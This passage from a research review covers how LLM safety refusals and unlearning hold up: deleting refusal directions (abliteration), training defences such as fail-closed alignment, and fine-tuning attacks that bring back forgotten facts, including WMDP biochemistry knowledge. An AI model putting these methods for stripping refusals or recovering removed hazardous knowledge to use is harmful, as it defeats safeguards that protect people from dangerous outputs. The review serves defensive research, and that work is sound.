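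It is less clear that these features are backups for refusal in particular, since some may be responding to a general disturbance. In Llama, nearly all the features that switched on did so at the marker that opens every text, and the descriptions of about 31% of these features mentioned punctuation or programming syntax. Amplifying the features in Gemma produced some refusals of harmless requests, but in Llama it mostly produced garbled text containing the word "no".

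### Training for more pathways

If refusal usually depends on one direction, the way models learn to refuse may be part of the reason. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the concentration partly to training examples that nearly all begin with the same words. To measure concentration, Labunets takes the activation for each harmful prompt, subtracts the average for harmless prompts, and stacks the results into a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

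$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest direction. If every row points the same way, the stable rank is 1. If the rows are equally long and divide evenly among four orthogonal directions, it is 4.

Labunets also proved that when the first tokens the model learns to produce are coded as a matrix with one column per token, the matrix's stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. The activations needn't follow this exactly, but in OLMo-2-1B, more varied openings went with higher stable ranks in the activations and made deleting a single direction less effective.

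Stable rank is measured on the original model, so this result comes fairly close to the kind of forecast the redundancy hypothesis requires. But the evidence comes from one small model, and it concerns resistance to deletion rather than recovery after fine-tuning. Stable rank also measures how widely the activations spread, and a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that any part of it is enough to produce the behaviour.

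Spreading refusal out can protect it by tying it to other abilities. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give longer, more detailed refusals. These models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after a refusal direction was deleted, but unlike the ordinary models, none stayed fully coherent. This points to entanglement at least as much as to redundancy.

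Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to create redundancy directly. They point out that ordinary models may have several refusal directions and still stop refusing after losing one. In Llama 3 8B, deleting a single direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 2.5% to over 90%.

Their training repeats the following cycle ten times:

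1. Find a direction whose deletion disables refusal in the current model.
2. Delete it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original.

After this training, deleting all ten directions raised Llama 3 8B's failure rate from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round deleted only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. Deleting that version's ten directions raised its failure rate from 0% to 97%. Both versions learned several directions that could induce refusal, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the difference.

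The contrast is less decisive than it looks, because the last training round deletes the same ten directions as the test. The test prompts were new, but the model had been trained to refuse with those directions deleted, and the comparison model had not. *INSEP* (2026) raises the related concern that a defence that hardens a model against one estimated direction may still fail against a newly estimated one.

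Coalson and Hong also tested newly estimated directions, which provides better evidence. In the trained Llama 3 8B, deleting a direction found by gradient search gave a failure rate of 17%, against 93% for the original model. Deleting a direction calculated from averages gave 0%, against 92%. In three other trained models, neither kind of direction gave more than 1.5%. The training therefore made refusal much less dependent on any one direction. It also helped against six kinds of prompt-based attack, where the average success rate across five models was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defences. The difference from the best of those defences was not quite statistically significant.

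However, only three of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when added, and the last five barely activated on harmful prompts, so the ten directions are not ten redundant pathways. Refusal survived the deletion of all ten, so something else must have been sustaining it. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find.

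Even so, this is the clearest case so far in which researchers deliberately changed a model's apparent redundancy and measured the effect. It is evidence that a behaviour with more independent support is harder to disable. In unlearning, the corresponding outcome is immediate forgetting. These experiments don't measure whether a disabled capability would return more easily under fine-tuning.

### Resistance through self-correction

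Steering can also fail without any spare representation of the behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain ordinary topics, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Sometimes a model went off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again with a better answer, even though the steering was still on.

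Another language model divided the responses into attempts and scored them. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models did so in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Because only one model restarted and improved at a substantial rate, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture or training.

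McKenzie and colleagues then identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful self-correction. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but without them the model still made more than one attempt about three quarters as often.

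If the model had a duplicate representation of the topic, the duplicate should have kept the first attempt on track. Instead, the first attempt failed, and the model recovered after producing text that it could read. To test the role of that text, McKenzie and colleagues began an unsteered model's answer with the off-topic opening. This model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did, so the off-topic text alone can be enough to prompt a correction.

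It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, the continuation scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

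A measure of duplicate information taken while the model reads the question would probably miss resistance that comes from self-correction, because self-correction depends on what the model writes later. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer could mistake self-correction for redundancy.

### From counting directions to testing them

The number of directions can serve as a redundancy score only if interventions show that each direction can produce the behaviour without the others. For ten candidate directions, a researcher would delete each one alone, then every set of nine, then all ten, while checking that the model's text stays coherent. If the directions are redundant, the behaviour should disappear only when all ten are deleted.

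In most ordinary chat models, safety refusal fails this test as soon as one direction is deleted. Coalson and Hong's trained model does much better on single deletions, but it also refuses with all ten directions deleted, so the test can't show that any of the ten is sufficient. Until someone finds what sustains refusal in that case, we can't treat the number of directions the training procedure found as the number of pathways the model could fall back on.

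## Does learning a fact in more ways make it harder to remove?

It is difficult to count the pathways in a finished model, but researchers who train a model can control how it learns each fact. If training on several wordings of a fact gives the model several pathways to it, that fact should be harder to unlearn. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this prediction in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*.

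### One wording or three

Wu and colleagues used two collections of invented facts. One has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 fictitious people, and the other is TOFU. They used GPT-4o to reword each fact. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" became "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They then fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B on four versions of the same facts. One version had a single text per fact, and the others had three paraphrases per fact in the forget set only, the retain set only, or both.

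They tried two main unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set for up to 75 steps. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

A larger $\alpha$ means stronger unlearning. They ran each method with one text per fact and with three, which makes four set-ups. All of these texts were worded differently from the training texts.

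Stronger unlearning removes more of the forget set but also damages the retain set, so a fair comparison has to cover the whole range of strengths. Wu and colleagues measured knowledge as the average probability of completing an unfamiliar description of a fact correctly, and divided it by its value before unlearning. If $\phi$ is the share of forget-set knowledge that remains and $\rho$ the share of retain-set knowledge, the score is the area under the trade-off curve:

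$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 \rho(\phi)\,d\phi$$

A model that lost the whole forget set before losing anything else would score 1. If both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, unlearning isn't selective and the score is 0.5. The table shows each model's average score across the four set-ups.

| Model and facts | Forget set paraphrased | Neither | Retain set paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
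| Llama2-7B, biographies | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, biographies | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The differences are small, but each kind of paraphrasing nearly always moved the score in the same direction. Compared with one text per fact, paraphrasing only the forget set lowered the score in 19 of 20 comparisons, and paraphrasing only the retain set raised it in 19. Paraphrasing both raised it in 18, with two ties.

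### Why the third result is a problem

Facts were slightly easier to remove from the fully paraphrased models than from the single-text models, so more encodings do not always make removal harder. A score that counted only the encodings of the forget set would therefore have ranked these two kinds of model in the wrong order.

In the last two columns of the table, the retain set is paraphrased. Paraphrasing the forget set as well lowers the normalised score by just under 0.01 on average, compared with 0.03 when the retain set has single texts. So on this score, the disadvantage of extra wordings mostly disappears when the retain set is paraphrased too, but the extra wordings still don't help to remove a fact.

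The loss from paraphrasing the forget set looks steadier on another of Wu and colleagues' measures, which is how much retain-set knowledge was left once unlearning had pushed the probability of the forgotten facts down to 0.1. For Llama2-7B on the biographies, paraphrasing the forget set lowered this by 0.05 both with a single-text retain set (from 0.17 to 0.12) and with a paraphrased one (from 0.24 to 0.19). Paraphrasing the retain set raised it by 0.07 in both cases, so the two opposing effects are roughly additive and the gain is slightly larger than the loss. On either measure, predicting the trade-off requires taking into account the retain set as well as the number of wordings of the target.

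### Facts that share a paragraph

In ordinary text, one paragraph usually contains many facts. To imitate this, Wu and colleagues trained models on three paraphrased paragraphs per person, each containing all the facts about that person, and then tried to remove individual facts. On the biographies, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.53 for Llama2-7B and to 0.48 for Gemma2-2B, so unlearning destroyed the facts it was meant to keep about as fast as the ones it was meant to remove.

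The scores rose to 0.57 and 0.56 when the forget set contained everything about ten people and so followed the paragraph boundaries. Scattered facts also became easier to remove when each had its own sentence in the paragraph (0.64 and 0.59). The models had seen three wordings of every fact in all these cases, so the number of wordings can't explain the differences. Entanglement with the retained facts is the more likely cause. Consistent with this, *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) estimated unlearning difficulty to be about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set.

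### Stronger memory or more pathways?

There are at least two reasons why paraphrasing the forget set might make it harder to unlearn. The model may know those facts better, or it may have more ways to retrieve them. Wu and colleagues didn't measure either one inside the models, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition. Each condition used the same number of passes through the data, so a model saw a fact with three paraphrases three times as often as a fact with one text. It also learned those facts better. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B gave the right completion of an unfamiliar description an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single texts. Showing the same sentence three times would have been a useful control.

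Three wordings may not create three pathways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Models that saw one biography per person could recite the text, but after fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they could answer hardly any about the rest. Models that saw several differently worded biographies per person could answer these questions. Probes showed that varied wording led the models to encode a person's details almost entirely at the tokens of the person's name, instead of spreading them over the other words of the biography. Paraphrasing may therefore gather a fact into one place that the model can use to answer many questions, which is closer to one good pathway than to several.

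Wu and colleagues suggest that this tidier storage makes unlearning easier, which would explain why paraphrasing everything helps. If that were the whole explanation, paraphrasing only the forget set should also help, but it made unlearning worse. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that paraphrasing some people's biographies made facts about other people easier to extract. Paraphrasing the retain set might likewise improve how the model stores the forget set, which would partly reconcile the explanation with the results, but nobody has checked this in Wu and colleagues' models.

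The explanation from stronger memory is also difficult to apply because "memorisation" can mean different things. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), which combines theory with experiments on small image classifiers, reports that unlearning was easier in networks that had memorised more. In that paper, memorising means fitting the noise in particular examples instead of a pattern they share. Recalling a fact from an unfamiliar description is nearly the opposite, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But "better memorised" is too vague to be a predictor.

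### How often a fact occurs

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) compared common and rare facts within the same model, whereas Wu and colleagues compared separately trained models. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million weights, on 10,000 invented biographies, and included the biographies of one group of people ten times as often as the rest. Then they made the models unlearn questions and answers about either the common or the rare group, and tested whether each model could still answer the questions and whether it could still complete the biographies.

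In the smallest model, unlearning where people worked pushed question-answering scores below 20% for both groups. But the model still completed the common biographies about 20 percentage points better than the others, a difference that testing only the questions would have missed. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies grew in larger models. Training the model to reply "I don't know" barely affected biography completion, which stayed above 98% for both groups.

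The same stored fact could produce both the biographies and the answers to questions, and unlearning may have blocked only the route from a question. The surviving biographies therefore don't establish that a second pathway exists. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) describes a general weakness of unlearning, in which a fact unlearned in one form stays largely intact in others.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For the same loss of general ability, unlearning removed rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. Even when the model stopped giving the common answers, it could still classify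 them as true or false almost as well as before.

These results support frequency as a rough predictor of immediate forgetting, and frequency is easy to calculate when a model's training data is public. They provide less evidence about redundancy. In the GPT-2 experiment, each extra biography used a new random combination of sentence templates, so the common facts also appeared in more wordings. In OLMo, a common fact probably differs from a rare one in other ways, such as how many other things the model knows about China.

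### Relearning through shared sentence structure

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Krishnan and colleagues attacked their models after unlearning, so their results concern immediate forgetting and damage to knowledge the models were meant to keep. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, does measure recovery, and examines why harmless fine-tuning data can bring forgotten facts back.

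An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), found that fine-tuning recovered more of the forgotten material when the text was closer to it in topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning sets differed in size, so some models got more training steps than others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even Lorem ipsum filler worked about as well as related text.

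They then separated topic from sentence structure on TOFU. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten authors, and tested whether it would name them again when asked, for example, for the full name of an author born in a particular city on a particular date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words. Yoon and colleagues scored the similarity of two strings as

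$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. By this measure, the second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23).

In one run, 47 steps of training on the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, although the set contained them. Training on the similarly worded questions about other authors restored 80% after 23 steps and 70% after 47. A retain-only model recovered none of the names from either set, so the restored names count as recovery rather than new learning. The test covers only ten authors, so each name changes the result by about ten percentage points. However, the same pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

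Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the suppression of stock phrases that begin most of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on these phrases faster than the loss on the names. When the researchers supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from starting the sentence, and fine-tuning on similar sentences undid that. This is a clear case of a blocked output, which requires only one surviving pathway.

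The evidence outside TOFU is weaker. For Harry Potter, passages about the character restored little, even though they contained answers to five of the ten test questions. Similarly phrased trivia about other fictional worlds restored roughly the original performance. On WMDP, Yoon and colleagues took sentences from a forgotten biochemistry article and replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that a zinc ion became a "baroque ion". Fine-tuning on these sentences restored almost all the lost knowledge, but they still named ACE, the enzyme the test questions were about, so some of the topic remained. Neither experiment included a retain-only model for comparison.

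### Paraphrasing before unlearning

If unlearning concentrates on a repeated phrase, varying the phrase should make it act on the name instead. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in the forget set in a different style, which they call syntactic diversification, and left the answers unchanged. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, the same fine-tuning attack restored no names, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer worked either.

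The extra variety also reduced the damage. The model's combined score on the retain set was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. Both scores are low, but the model that didn't recover the removed facts was the less damaged of the two, so general damage can't explain its resistance.

The attack still used the old question format, which no longer matched what the model had been trained to forget. An attacker who used similarly varied questions might do better, but this wasn't tested. The experiment shows that diversification blocks one way of recovering the names, but it doesn't show that the names are gone.

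Wu and colleagues' unlearning set-ups partly test this. For models trained on single texts, unlearning with three wordings of each fact instead of one improved the trade-off by 0.01 to 0.07 in all six comparisons on the biographies, but made no difference on TOFU. Their paraphrases may have been too similar, because they asked GPT-4o only to rephrase, whereas Yoon and colleagues discarded rewrites that resembled each other.

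Varied wording in the text from which a model learns the target thus seems to make immediate forgetting somewhat harder if the retain set stays the same. Varied wording in the text used for unlearning can instead make forgetting faster and recovery less likely. Nobody appears to have varied the number of wordings during learning and then measured recovery. The closest result is from Hu and colleagues' "Anthony Mark" experiment, in which a pair of names returned more readily the more often it had occurred, but that experiment varied repetition rather than wording.

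Suitable models for the missing experiment may already exist. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained open models with 1 and 8 billion weights, inserting biographies and other texts into the training data at random, from zero to 256 times each. They also released models trained on paraphrases of inserted texts. Unlearning the same facts from both kinds of model, then attacking the models, could help separate the effects of repetition from those of variety. Testing whether variety had created more pathways would still require ablation experiments before the unlearning.

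## Do scores computed on the original model predict how unlearning will go?

Measuring wording and frequency requires the training data, which a developer may not have. A score computed from the model itself would avoid that problem. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose one called Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), intended for use before unlearning. It rates each item in a forget set from 0 (easy to unlearn) to 1 (hard).

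### From circuits to a score

A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that contribute most to a particular answer. Ablating every connection in turn would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimate importance from gradients. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$\text{importance}(e) = \Delta a_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m(x(\alpha))}{\partial a_v}\,d\alpha$$

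Here $\Delta a_u$ is the change in $u$'s output when the researcher alters the input, and the gradient measures how sensitive $m$, the model's confidence in the answer, is to the activation at $v$. The integral averages that gradient over inputs $x(\alpha)$ from the original to the altered one, because the gradient at a single point can miss connections with nonlinear effects.

The score then takes five steps:

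1. Extract a circuit from the original model for each item in the forget set.
2. Run trial unlearning with GradDiff to find a small group of items whose loss ends up high (easy to unlearn) and another whose loss stays low (hard). Repeat with five random seeds and keep the items that turn up every time.
3. Extract one circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group, again from the original model.
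4. Write every circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per possible connection, and calculate each item's similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and to the hard circuit, $s_H$.
5. Combine the two similarities:

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

Suppose an item's circuit and both reference circuits have 100 connections each, and the item shares 60 with the easy reference and 80 with the hard one. The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 0.8, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.2. The score is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, which places the item closer to the hard reference.

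The score depends only on the ratio of the two distances. An item with a similarity of 0.9 to both references and an item with a similarity of 0.1 to both references both score 0.5, although the second item's circuit hardly resembles either reference.

### Harder and easier forget sets

Cheng and colleagues used the score to pick hard and easy forget sets from TOFU, then unlearned them from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the same settings as for the benchmark's default set of 400 questions. They measured efficacy as 100 minus the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

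| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own output probabilities. On average, the hard sets lowered efficacy by 14.1 points and the easy sets raised it by 3.3. Unlearning the hard sets also did slightly more damage, with an average retain score of 64.3 instead of 66.7. In a second experiment, on models that recommend films, hard sets lowered efficacy by about 20 points.

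The score therefore picks out difficult items better than easy ones, and it does so for methods other than GradDiff, whose runs produced the references. The size of the gap is less certain because the paper gives a single efficacy before unlearning, 22.0, instead of one for each set. If the original model answered the hard questions more accurately than the others, part of the gap existed before unlearning.

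Text length doesn't explain the CUD scores (the correlation is −0.02), and neither does topic, judging by the most frequent words in the hard and easy groups. But when Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the references with UNDIAL instead of GradDiff, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones, so the scores depend partly on the method used for the trial runs.

CUD's difficulty ratings also have a correlation of −0.27 with those from an earlier measure, Memory Removal Difficulty, which treats an item as hard if small changes to the weights barely affect its probability. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different kinds of difficulty. That is plausible, but comparing how well each predicts unlearning on the same items would be more informative than the correlation between them.

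### Deep circuits and redundant circuits

Cheng and colleagues report that hard items rely on longer and deeper pathways. The evidence for depth is fairly direct. The connection from the MLP in layer 2 to the one in layer 6, counting from zero, appeared in 46.6% of easy circuits and 22.6% of hard ones. The connection from layer 9's MLP straight to the output appeared in 20.0% of easy circuits and 36.0% of hard ones. Both kinds of circuit use all of the listed connections, but at different frequencies. These frequencies don't show how many steps a pathway has, so "longer" has less support than "deeper".

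Easy circuits reused a few connections heavily, while hard circuits used many connections more evenly. Cheng and colleagues interpret the more even use as a sign of "redundant and entangled representations".

The spread across items does not measure redundancy, however, because redundancy is a property of a single item. Suppose ten facts each depend on one connection that no other fact uses. Counts of how often each connection is used would be perfectly even, but each fact would be lost if its connection failed. A fact with two interchangeable pathways and a fact that needs both could also have identical circuits, because the ones and zeros record only which connections matter. And a circuit drawn from gradients may omit dormant backups, a problem conditional co-ablation was designed to solve. CUD measures resemblance to circuits that resisted unlearning, whatever the reason they resisted.

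### A forecast that needs trial runs

Once the reference circuits exist, CUD can score a new item using only the original model. Building those circuits requires repeated unlearning, which took about an hour for a tenth of TOFU. CUD is therefore an original-model score calibrated on unlearned models. Calibrating on past outcomes is normal for a forecast, but it makes the choice of test items important. Items that resisted GradDiff in the trial runs will probably resist it again, so a stricter test would build the references from one group of TOFU's fictional authors and score a different group.

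A developer would also want to know whether references built for one kind of knowledge work for another. If they don't, the developer has to unlearn part of the hazardous knowledge before getting a forecast about the rest.

Cheng and colleagues measured forgetting immediately after unlearning and didn't attack the models afterwards, so a high score could be associated with more recovery, less recovery or neither. They also held the training settings constant, which left the hard sets less thoroughly forgotten. A relearning attack on those models would therefore start from unequal levels of forgetting.

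### What failed to predict difficulty in image classifiers

CUD addresses a gap that Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues pointed out in *Position: Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024). They made image classifiers unlearn one training image at a time, using four unlearning methods and three small-image datasets. They scored the outcome for each image by combining how well the model forgot it with how well the model's performance on test images held up. They then checked six factors that researchers commonly assume make unlearning hard.

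Four of the factors tracked the outcome: the loss of accuracy needed to change the model's prediction, the distance the weights moved, the number of unlearning steps, and whether an attacker could still tell that the image had been in the training data. All four require running the unlearning first. The two factors available beforehand, the image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary and its similarity to the remaining training data, showed no clear relationship with the outcome. Cheng and colleagues list both among the factors the study found to explain difficulty, but Rizwan and colleagues report the opposite.

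Even the successful factors are weaker than they look. With three of the methods, the correlation between test accuracy after unlearning and the outcome score was at least 0.91 on every dataset, but a high correlation was almost guaranteed because the outcome score includes test performance. With the fourth method, SalUn, which changes only weights that seem important to the forgotten image, the correlation ranged from −0.33 to 0.44. The SalUn results don't fit well with Rizwan and colleagues' description of the factors as independent of the unlearning algorithm.

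Their explanation for SalUn reverses Cheng and colleagues' explanation of hard items. They suggest that an easy image may be spread over many neurons, while a difficult one may occupy a small, identifiable group that a selective method can change without much damage. Neither paper tests its explanation by intervening on the components. If both are right about their own cases, how hard an item is to unlearn depends on how well the method matches the way the model stores it.

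### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

If unlearning fails because the method doesn't suit how the model stores a fact, locating the fact first should help. The best-known evidence against this comes from research on model editing, which replaces one fact with another. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

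Hase and colleagues expected edits to work best in the layers where tracing showed that restoration had the largest effect. Instead, for an editing method called ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Success varied more with other methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

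They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. This differs from redundancy, because a layer that could store a fact after an edit may not have held a copy before it, and only existing copies would help a model recover a removed fact.

Poor localisation could also explain the result, since causal tracing may find the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied distillation, removed this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the place themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU's retain set, then trained each model on the forget set while allowing changes to only a random 10% of its value vectors, the rows of MLP weights that are thought to hold facts. Whatever the model learned from the forget set therefore had to be in that 10%.

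They made the models unlearn the authors in two ways. One changed only the vectors that held the facts, and the other changed only an equal number of randomly chosen vectors elsewhere. The score was the area under a curve of forgetting against retention. With NPO on the Llama model, the correct vectors scored 0.619 and the random ones 0.625. Across four methods and both models, none of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31).

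The training that changed random vectors left the vectors that held the facts unchanged, so it can't have deleted anything from them. The new weights must have counteracted the stored facts or blocked their effect on the answer. That arm of the experiment was therefore suppression, and the scores couldn't distinguish it from the other arm. Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning doesn't depend on a unique set of weights, which holds for the outputs they measured. They ran no relearning attack, so their result doesn't show whether the correct location matters for recovery.

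Some studies find a benefit even by conventional measures. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reports that choosing critical weights by its own strategy, then fine-tuning only those weights on the retained data, gave better trade-offs than earlier methods.

### Where a fact is formed and where it is read out

Recalling a fact takes at least two stages, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* treats a fact as having a location. When a model processes an athlete's name, MLPs in fairly early layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later components pick out the sport and move it to the position where the model answers. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, call these stages fact lookup and attribute extraction. They argue that causal tracing and similar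 methods, which measure effects on the output, tend to find the extraction stage. An edit there may stop the model from naming the sport while leaving that information available inside the model.

To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either the lookup MLPs or a similar number of weights selected by output tracing.

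The relearning attack fine-tuned the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. It recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by output tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes of the early layers showed the same pattern, identifying the original sport almost perfectly after output-tracing edits and least accurately after lookup edits.

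This is direct evidence that location can affect recovery, but it comes from one task. On the paper's other tasks, relearning was too easy or too hard to separate the methods, whichever weights were chosen. With only three sports, guessing would be right about a third of the time. If the recovery figures are plain accuracies, 20% is below chance, and the edited models were probably still favouring the wrong sport they had learned. A model that had never known the athletes would have been a better comparison.

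The number of pathways can differ between the two stages. Suppose one group of lookup MLPs supplies a fact to five extraction routes. Cutting four routes leaves the fifth, and even if an edit blocks all five, a little fine-tuning may reopen one. Editing the lookup MLPs cuts off the fact from all five at once. Counting only extraction routes would give this fact a high redundancy score, which would be a reasonable warning against editing near the output but would be misleading about editing the lookup MLPs.

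### Planting facts in known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models stored their facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known weights, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues had done, and attacked the models after unlearning. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three for the forget set and three for the retain set, and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding a few parts such as the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

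The share had to be that large because at 1% or 2%, neither model memorised the details well enough to use. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than when training could change every weight.

Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which applies GradDiff only to the weights that hold the forget set. Of the existing methods, SimNPO can change any weight, AlphaEdit changes MLPs in early-to-middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change. Localisation precision measures how well the weight changes separated the weights that hold the forget set from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns show the percentage of tokens the model still got right, first in the email addresses it was meant to forget and then in a different kind of personal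 detail about the people it was meant to remember.

| Method | Localisation precision | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad's precision is high because the researchers gave it the location of the right weights. SimNPO made the models forget most of each address, even though its changes were barely more concentrated in those weights than they would be by chance. It also did more general damage, especially in the larger model, where it lowered the MMLU score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

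Boglioni and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on details of other people the models had memorised, then prompting them 200 times about each of the 100 forgotten people. A person counted as leaked if the correct detail appeared at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of the forget set, the SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the OracleGrad model leaked the fewest. The AlphaEdit leaks are poor evidence of resurfacing, though, because that model still produced most of each address correctly before the attack.

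Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their results for email addresses support this, but those for phone numbers and driver's licences complicate it. On these, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite a precision of at most 0.516. In one comparison, the two methods leaked the licences of exactly the same people. Selectively changing the right weights was therefore not necessary to resist this attack.

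The attack was also fairly weak. It reused the procedure that had taught the models to answer questions, which trains only small adapters in the last two layers. Fine-tuning all the weights could recover details that this attack missed. OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the location of the weights it changes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The missing control is GradDiff applied to an equally large random set of weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues included that kind of control but didn't run an attack, while Boglioni and colleagues ran an attack without the control. Combining the two designs would show whether location alone makes removal last.

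### Known location and number of pathways

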